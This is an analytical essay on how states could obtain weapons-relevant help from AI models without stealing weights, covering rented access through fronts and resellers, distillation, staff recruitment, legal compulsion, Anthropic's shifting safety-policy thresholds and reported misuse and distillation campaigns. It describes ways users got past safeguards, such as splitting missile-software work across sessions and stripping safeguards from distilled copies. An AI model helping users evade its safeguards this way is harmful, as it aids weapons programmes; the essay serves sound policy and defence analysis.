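# How states can use weapons-relevant AI without stealing model weights

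## What a state can get from a model without holding its weights

Some AI developers have published safety policies that require them to protect a model against theft by state hackers if it could help a state's weapons programme. But a state can also get that help without stealing the model. It can rent the model through a company that hides the real customer, train its own model on the rented model's answers, hire the developer's staff, or use its own laws to make a company cooperate.

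Copying a model means copying its weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model without the developer and alter it at will. Most users of leading models have only hosted access, in which the model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. They reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these open-weight models and note that nobody can recall them after release. The developer of a hosted model keeps far more control because it can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account, or repair a fault for every user at once.

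A weapons programme wants weapons uplift, the extra ability to build a weapon that it gains from using a model. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to a model and comparing it with a group that has none. The results so far are mixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares biological trials, including one with 57 novices working at computers, which found that AI access raised their accuracy about fourfold. Another, with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found no significant gain on its main measure and a modest one at intermediate steps. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 experts and found at most a mild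 effect, but it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Little can be inferred from these trials about how much a state would gain from a model. An established programme has trained staff, laboratories and money. It may gain less than a novice would because its staff already know most of what the model could provide, or it may gain more because they can act on advice that a novice could not follow.

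### Why developers guard the weights

The case for protecting weights first owes much to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that supplied the field's vocabulary. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make AI expensive to develop. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning its layout before training. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

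RAND also focused on weights, the most valuable asset, because they were the one a company could most plausibly secure. Weights fill terabytes of storage, and few employees need to read them in full, so a security team can keep them in a few places and monitor what leaves. An engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But how easily a company can secure its weights has no bearing on how a state would prefer to get help from the model.

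Theft also frees the thief from the developer's rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of a model's safeguards sit in the weights, and that a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Developers still take the danger seriously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it expected to need a standard to stop weight theft by "state-level adversaries", in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the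 weights and the model's alignment, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong.

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easy.
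- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

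In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it.

RAND explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs from its security levels, treating it as a separate problem. A company could therefore meet SL4 in full and still sell a subscription to a weapons laboratory's front company. RAND's list of 38 attack methods does include distillation, bribes and planting job candidates, but only as ways to reach or imitate the weights. Some of its defences would also limit API misuse slightly. SL3, for instance, includes monitoring for malicious queries and a cap on queries per set of credentials, which would slow a customer with one account but do much less against one with thousands.

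### Four routes round theft

The simplest route is to become a customer. A state that a developer refuses to serve can buy through a front company, which hides the real buyer, or through a proxy reseller, which sells access through accounts it controls. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes companies from excluded countries gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI has complained of Chinese companies using networks of unauthorised resellers. The state gets the same model as other customers, and new models as they are released, but the model still refuses some requests, and the developer can monitor use and revoke access.

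How well the monitoring works depends on who sees the traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), makes this point. It also describes networks of accounts in which a new account immediately replaces any that the developer closes, so a developer may have to revoke access many times.

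Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually begins with the same accounts and gives the state a weaker copy of some of the original's skills, which it can keep. How strong the copy is depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Asia Times that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also warned that copiers can strip out the original's protections, the Washington Examiner (2026) reported.

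How much a copier gains is in dispute. CNAS considers the evidence strong enough to treat distillation as a strategic threat, but concedes that measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Sokhansanj (2026) replies in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to a model already near the frontier, or whether safeguards carry over. The copy runs with no developer monitoring it, but the copier can learn only from the answers it gets. A model that reliably refuses weapons questions will therefore pass on its programming and scientific reasoning, but little of the weapons knowledge it withholds.

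A state that recruits a developer's staff gains their know-how, including the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of these insights can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen, so computer security alone cannot protect them. It proposes compartmentalisation, so that few employees know the whole of anything important. Against the most capable states, this could extend to isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, which would seriously hinder ordinary research. A state that recruits staff would still need chips and data to turn their know-how into a working model.

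A state can use the law to compel companies to help it, but what it can obtain depends on which companies fall under its control. A government with a leading developer on its soil can give that developer orders. The London defence institute RUSI, discussing a US order to Anthropic in June 2026, observed in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A government without such a developer can still compel the customers of one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for barring Chinese-controlled firms wherever they operate, since Chinese law can require them to share data and work with the intelligence services. China also has capable developers, and Anthropic's 2026 position on open-weight models suggested that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services. Securing weights against theft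 does little to prevent any of this. RAND acknowledged that its analysis mostly assumed a foreign thief, and that companies would find their weights much harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services act against domestic targets.

| Way in | What the state holds | Cost | Secrecy | Do the safeguards still apply? | Can the developer cut it off? | Does the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
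| Weight theft | The whole model | High: a skilled operation, plus computers to run the model | Good unless someone detects the breach; later use is invisible to the developer | No, the thief can remove them | No | Yes, until newer models overtake it |
| Accounts | Use of the whole model | Low: usage fees and a front | The buyer's name is hidden, but the developer or cloud company can see the questions | Yes, unless the user gets round them | Yes, one account at a time | Only the answers already received |
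| Distillation | A weaker copy of some skills | Medium to high: many queries, then training | Poor during collection, good afterwards | On the original, yes; on the copy, only if its maker wants them | The collection, yes; the copy, no | Yes, and others can copy the copy |
| Recruitment | Know-how | Moderate for the person, very high to build a frontier model | Open hiring is visible; a quiet conversation is not | There are none on know-how | No | Yes, losing value as methods change |
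| Legal compulsion | Control of a company's service, data or model | Low in money, possibly high in politics and lost trade | Varies with the law | Depends on the order | A foreign developer can drop a compelled customer; a compelled developer can only resist its government | As long as the law reaches the company |

The cost rankings are rough. A theft costs a state much less if it already runs a large hacking service than if it must build one first.

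### One state, four choices

A hypothetical mid-sized state has a weapons programme with competent scientists, a modest intelligence service, few AI chips and no developer near the frontier. US companies will not sell to it. It could try to steal a model, since even poor states spend heavily on hacking, and RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. But a developer at SL4 should stop most attacks this state could attempt, and if a theft succeeded, the state would still need the hardware to run the model.

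A state without the weights can open accounts through a trading company abroad. Its questions then run on someone else's computers, so a direct question about the weapon is likely to be refused and may expose the programme. It is safer for the state to use the model for the ordinary work that surrounds any large technical project, such as software, translation and routine engineering. Filters that examine the content of questions will flag little of this work, and the developer would have a reason to refuse it only if it knew who was asking.

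The state has less reason to use distillation than a large state would, because it has little computing power and can download an open-weight model for free. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year in early 2026, and Amodei wrote that November that US companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Distillation would close, at most, part of that gap. The state may do better to wait for foreign developers to catch up and publish their models.

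Because of the same shortage of chips, a specialist in training the largest models would have no hardware to train them on. An engineer who can adapt an open model to the programme's own data would be a more useful recruit and cost less, and need never have worked for a leading developer.

A state that cannot compel Anthropic or OpenAI can still compel its own banks, universities and engineering firms. Some of these may hold genuine accounts with foreign developers willing to serve them. A firm with a long trading history can honestly pass a developer's checks when it signs up, and the government can order it to share its access a year later. The state still relies on an account, but one that is harder to detect than a front company's because the firm is real.

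This state would probably use an open model for sensitive questions and hosted access, bought or commandeered, for everything else. Better protection of the weights would not change that plan, but it would still matter, because theft remains the surest way for the state to get the full model without safeguards or monitoring. The value of that access depends on where weapons uplift comes from. If it comes mainly from answers that safeguards block, developers are right to prioritise preventing theft. If a programme gains more from general competence in science and engineering, an ordinary account already supplies much of it, and checking customers matters more than securing the weights. We cannot tell from the published trials which is the case.

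The following eight cases date from 2024 to 2026. The public record of each is detailed enough to show how one of these routes worked, or how a company or government tried to close it.

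## Anthropic's threshold for help to state weapons programmes

In March 2025 Anthropic added a capability threshold to its safety policy that a model would reach if it could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Within a year the company had removed the reference to states. The wording determines which attackers the company plans for, and whether it plans for theft of the weights, misuse by paying customers, or both.

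Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and dates from September 2023. Early versions set out the protections a model would need once it had a given dangerous capability. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level had a deployment standard, which limits what users can do with a model, and a security standard, which protects the weights and the systems around them from theft.

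### The 2025 wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May, kept the March wording. It has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CBRN-4 when it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that have relevant expert teams. Anthropic's examples are new weapon designs, much faster work on existing processes, and a dramatic fall in technical barriers.

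An appendix gave a more testable definition, under which a model would meet CBRN-4 if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come near the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition is narrower than the threshold itself. It offers no way to measure help to a nuclear programme, and it starts from fairly junior scientists, although the threshold concerns programmes with experts. A state with more skilled biologists could gain a good deal from a model that did not meet the definition.

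For CBRN-3, Anthropic required the ASL-3 standards, which are meant to stop misuse and weight theft by non-state attackers. For CBRN-4, it said only that it expected to need ASL-4 standards for both deployment and security, and planned to describe them in a later update. Elsewhere in the policy, under a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic noted that ASL-4 security would protect the weights from theft by state-level adversaries. It gave no matching description of ASL-4 deployment, so outsiders could not tell what the company would do about a state that paid to use the model.

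Anthropic promised to describe the required safeguards before it trained or deployed any model that reached the threshold. It replaced the scheme in February 2026 without writing out the ASL-4 standards.

### How the states dropped out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought every leading developer should do. Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic put protection against well-resourced attackers in its recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally.

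Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold called "novel chemical/biological weapons production". The new threshold covered help to "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", in producing weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in May 2026, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, left it unchanged. A model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Such a model would let a well-resourced team take a new agent from design to use without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, there might be hundreds of these specialists, and the team might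 have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from the best international programmes. The footnotes also set the baseline as a world with only the AI models of 2023, and require the harm only to match that of COVID-19.

| Version | Who would gain | Weapons | Help that counts | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Substantial uplift, including faster work on existing processes | ASL-4 standards, never written |
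| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Chemical and biological, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Significant help | From Anthropic, at least ASL-3 strength over more uses; from the industry, security near SL4 |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | A well-resourced team that lacks a top specialist | New chemical and biological weapons, with damage like that of COVID-19 or worse | Doing the specialist's part of the work | The same as in version 3.0 |

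The current wording does not exclude states, since a state programme can still be the "well-resourced team", but it changes which kinds of state programme count. Suppose a government has money and young scientists but no leading specialist in the weapon it wants. A model that did the specialist's work would meet the threshold under any of the three wordings, provided that the weapon was new and destructive enough. Another government might already employ such specialists and want to produce a known agent faster. In 2025 the phrase "substantially accelerating existing processes" described this second case exactly. In version 3.4 the threshold for new weapons does not cover it, because the agent is known and the government already has the specialists. The lower threshold, for known weapons, does not cover it either, because it concerns people with basic technical backgrounds.

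The second government would still face the filters that Anthropic built against novices, since these apply to everyone. But under Anthropic's own weapons thresholds, that government would not give the company a reason to build anything stronger.

There is a fair case for the new wording, because it is easier to test whether a model can replace a missing specialist than whether it gives "substantial uplift" to an unnamed government. A model that can replace a specialist is also dangerous whoever uses it. The scarce skill is the right thing to watch if the worry is that more groups will become able to cause a pandemic, but it is less suitable if the worry is a programme that already exists.

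Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in version 3.0, which it described in the changelog as a comprehensive rewrite without listing the removal. It still names weapons development as one field in which fully automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it tests for that threshold only in AI research. Its usage policy also forbids customers to design weapons of any kind, so Claude may well refuse a nuclear question. But no result from testing Claude on nuclear weapons would now cross a weapons threshold. Only states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the two deletions together removed the clearest example of what CBRN-4 covered.

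Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. If a model meets the current threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and share policy recommendations with governments. It includes security near SL4, the RAND level aimed at leading cyber powers, only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic has also promised to delay development under certain conditions, for instance if it has a clear lead, but only for models that can automate AI research. A model could therefore cross the weapons threshold without triggering any of these promises, although the company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

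The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises a good argument for safety and also decides "what is a good argument". Anthropic's answer is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendations. It must use an outside reviewer only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and withholds important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

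Anthropic has so far not declared the higher threshold crossed. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, the company stopped short of saying in its August 2026 report that its models can replace the scarce expertise needed for new weapons.

### Which routes the clauses reach

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists the attackers that the security standard should stop from stealing the weights: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left out state programmes that target it specifically, whether through new attack techniques or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with similar means.

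Its reason was that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to such attackers' ability to do harm. That position was coherent in 2025, when Anthropic had tests showing that its models were well short of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, withdraws that assurance for current models because the evidence is no longer certain. The policy's firm commitment is still to a minimum of ASL-3 security, though actual security may be well above that. In its public roadmap, Anthropic aims to substantially harden its internal systems by July 2027, and it has built prototypes of isolated working environments.

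The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders" and any insider whom a state has compromised from the threats it covers. A footnote in version 2.2 defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the employees a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on every question, more likely to cause this than a theft, and argued that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument works for novices, where the number of users matters, but a weapons programme needs only one copy of the model.

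The ASL-3 deployment standard covers rented use. It requires Anthropic to map how someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, monitor use, and repair any breach quickly. Testers must also show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The standard applies to the content of questions and answers and, for ordinary customers, does not depend on who is asking.

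Anthropic's planned identity checks were for partners who needed the safeguards adjusted, such as safety testers. Its policy page still carries an October 2024 description of this "enhanced due diligence process", which would weigh a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work (Anthropic, 2026). Everyone else would get the model with the standard safeguards.

The recommendation in version 3.4 is broader than either 2025 standard. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument covering both theft of the weights and "usage of product surfaces", meaning hosted access. Even attackers with ample resources and staff should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For automated research, Anthropic extends the recommendation to users "backed by top-tier states" and to insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

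| Route | ASL-3 security, version 2.2 | ASL-3 deployment, version 2.2 | New weapons, version 3.4 | Automated research, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | No | Yes, for dangerous answers | Yes, including well-resourced users | Yes, including users backed by leading states |
| Distillation | No | Only by withholding dangerous answers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Recruitment | Theft by staff without access to the weights | Staff's use of the model, not their know-how | Theft of weights, not know-how | Misuse by insiders of any rank, not know-how |
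| Legal compulsion | No | No | No | No |

In October 2024 Anthropic removed from its ASL-2 security standard a commitment to protect against distillation, saying that the models stored under that standard were not yet dangerous enough. It added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but the ASL-3 standard, which covers those models, does not mention it. The phrase "usage of product surfaces" could be stretched to cover a customer who collects answers to train another model, but Anthropic does not ask developers to make an argument about harm from a model that somebody else runs.

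Anthropic's threshold covers recruitment only where an employee might take the weights or misuse a model inside the company. No clause covers a researcher who leaves with knowledge of the company's training methods.

The policy does not address legal compulsion, and its strictest rule for insiders would be a poor substitute. That rule is meant to stop employees, up to the chief executive, from getting round the internal usage policy, but a company under a lawful order could change the usage policy instead. The public might not learn the details, because Anthropic may withhold parts of a Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions, although it must disclose that it has withheld something.

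### The states that gain and the states that steal

In version 3.4, the team that would benefit from a dangerous model has a few million dollars and some recent PhD graduates. Such a team could not carry out the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop, but it could easily afford an account to use the model.

A model helps a weapons programme most when the programme has money and staff but lacks rare skills. Only a few states, those with large intelligence services, can steal a model from a well-defended company, and they are more likely to have the rare skills already. To the extent that this holds, raising security from ASL-3 towards SL4 mainly stops the governments that would gain least from the model, while those that would gain most use it as customers.

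The argument's weak point is its assumption that states with good hackers also have good weapons scientists. A state may have nuclear weapons and formidable hackers but nobody who has ever worked on a biological weapon. A capable thief could also pass stolen weights to an ally that could never have taken them itself. The argument is therefore a reason to put more effort into checking customers, but a poor one for putting less into guarding weights.

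Anthropic's September report gives some idea of who rents access to AI models. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including four attempts to develop conventional weapons and five biological research projects that could have supported weapons work.

The closest example of this mismatch is a cell in northern Yemen. Anthropic found it working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range above 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers, with one instance of the model writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. Its members hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed it. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through. The cell test-fired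 a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

Other users came from countries with some of the world's strongest hacking services. One, whom Anthropic links to Chinese research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing air-defence targets. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Another was an espionage group whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. It used Claude to run intrusions against Ukrainian and other European targets. SL4 is meant to defend against attackers of this class, but they were using Claude through the hosted service.

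That complicates the mismatch argument. Renting is attractive to strong states as well as weak ones, perhaps because a military researcher cannot simply ask the intelligence service to steal a model and then wait for it. The cases show that people working for states rent Claude, but we cannot infer from them how rare theft is, because Anthropic can only see what happens on its own accounts, and a stolen copy running in a government laboratory would leave no trace there.

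They also fall partly outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, because none of the versions discussed here has a threshold for conventional weapons such as missiles, drones and electronic warfare. Anthropic acted against these users under its usage policy and, in several cases, its ban on customers from certain countries. It has since added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

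### Do deployment safeguards already cover renting?

A defender of Anthropic's approach could answer that the deployment standard exists to deal with paying customers. A filter that blocks explanations of how to make a pathogen more dangerous blocks them for a government virologist as well as for a teenager, so it doesn't depend on detecting front companies.

Two of the biological cases support this reply. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models, and found that the filter had stopped every exchange on the application. In the other case, a researcher abroad planned work on adapting bird flu to mammals.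 Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help.

Anthropic has also begun testing its filters with states in mind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states the aim of staying ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". To do this, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders it pays to find them. On eight questions tested against three generations of its biological weapons filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. According to Anthropic, the system took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

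This is good evidence that Anthropic can find holes in a filter quickly. But the test measures whether someone can extract an answer the filter should block, not how much a state could gain from answers the filter allows by design.

These limits come from the purpose of the safeguards. Anthropic has described the original ASL-3 deployment measures as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in CBRN weapons development. The biological filter was meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. The users in the September report's three other biological cases were professionals. One used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant proposal, in about an hour, for research on how viruses of the smallpox family evade the immune system. The other two, on state-backed programmes, worked on venoms and toxins that could be used as medicines or weapons. One of these two asked Claude to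 keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The filter hardly interfered with the professionals' work, and Anthropic writes that this was by design in the toxin cases.

It is unclear whether the scientists intended harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, referred to "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and adds that people inside a weapons programme may not know what their work is for, as was true of most researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme. A filter that reads only the text has even less information about the purpose of the work than those researchers had.

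The reply therefore holds for questions whose answers are dangerous in anyone's hands, but not for work that is harmless in a hospital laboratory and alarming in a military one. An experienced programme is likely to need a lot of that work. Stricter filters could cover more of it, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of dual-use biology. The burden falls mostly on legitimate scientists, who ask the same questions.

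Filters also protect only the traffic they run on. The August Risk Report disclosed that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A state that had placed someone among those contractors would have had access to the models without that safeguard.

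Anthropic now concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. This requires information about the account and the institution behind it, and some retention of customers' data. Even then, a user's affiliation is only a rough indicator of risk. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban also fails if the company cannot recognise a customer who returns. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator had also used code largely written by Claude to make the platform send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

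## The campaigns to copy Claude and other US models through fake accounts

When a developer closes an account, the user keeps the answers it has already received. A company can train its own model on those answers, and the developer cannot switch that model off. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers for this purpose through about 24,000 fake accounts. By September, US agencies had accused six companies. All six are commercial developers, but Chinese military researchers have published papers that describe the same technique on a much smaller scale.

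### How one model learns from another

Distillation uses a stronger model, the "teacher", to improve another, the "student", which is usually smaller. The student can normally write fluent text already, because its developer has trained it on trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code. Distillation then makes it better at particular tasks.

The copier writes prompts that exercise a skill it wants, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. It throws out the bad ones. For programming and mathematics, a computer can do much of this sorting by running the code or checking the result. The copier then trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. The student reads a prompt and gives a probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer, and a formula turns those probabilities into a penalty:

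penalty = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

A token that the student gave a 50% chance of coming next adds about 0.7 to the penalty, and a token it gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights in small steps to lower the total penalty, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The copier needs the teacher's text for this, but not its weights.

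The amounts of text used for training can be small. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report carried by AsiaOne. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

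Answers that include the reasoning are more useful for copying a model than answers alone, because the model being trained can learn the method as well as the conclusion. Developers often hide part of a model's reasoning from users. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, one of the three companies, had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and write it out step by step.

The stronger model can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to the same question, and the teacher scores each against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher serves as the reward model. Because the copier uses the teacher's judgement, the student may arrive at good answers that the teacher would never have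 written, but it can't reliably improve where the teacher can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

A copy made in any of these ways is partial because the student model is trained on answers that show only some of what the teacher model can do. Thousands of answers about repairing software, for example, teach it little about chemistry. A smaller model can also store less of what it learns, and it may imitate the style of expert answers without being able to solve new problems. The copier still needs chips to train and run the copy.

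A copy doesn't have to keep the original model's safeguards. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, which makes the model refuse certain requests. A copier who asks only about programming will see few refusals and can delete those from the training data. Other safeguards are separate filters that check questions and answers on the developer's computers, so collecting the model's answers doesn't copy the filters. Whoever makes the copy decides what restrictions it will have. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

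### What Anthropic found

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, in the three campaigns it described in February. In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of a fourth, larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported the letter's figures, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* identified the skills the operators sought.

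| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
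| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, using and coordinating tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by AI agents | The letter named operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory |

An AI agent here means a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic thought the skills this requires were what most set Claude apart from its competitors.

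DeepSeek is the best known of the companies because the low reported cost of its R1 model alarmed investors in January 2025. It accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

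Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions. Besides the evidence in the table, it had matching internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users on their own systems. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its account, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Other US developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models, as Defense One (2026) reported. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

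Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled firms from using Claude even outside China, though some other US developers lawfully sell access to these firms' foreign subsidiaries. The three companies therefore bought access from proxy resellers, whose accounts were spread across Anthropic's service and several cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

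Many of those customers are probably ordinary people. An April report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee found vendors openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, at a fraction of the official price. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. But the committee also listed Alibaba, the search company Baidu, and Peking and Tsinghua universities among the customers of such services. A developer that finds a reseller's accounts may learn little about who is behind each request.

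The campaign attributed to Alibaba began on 22 April, two months after Anthropic announced its defences, and ran until 5 June. In those 45 days the operators had about 75% more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. The defences had not made copying impractical, though they may have made it slower or more expensive.

### The US government's accusations

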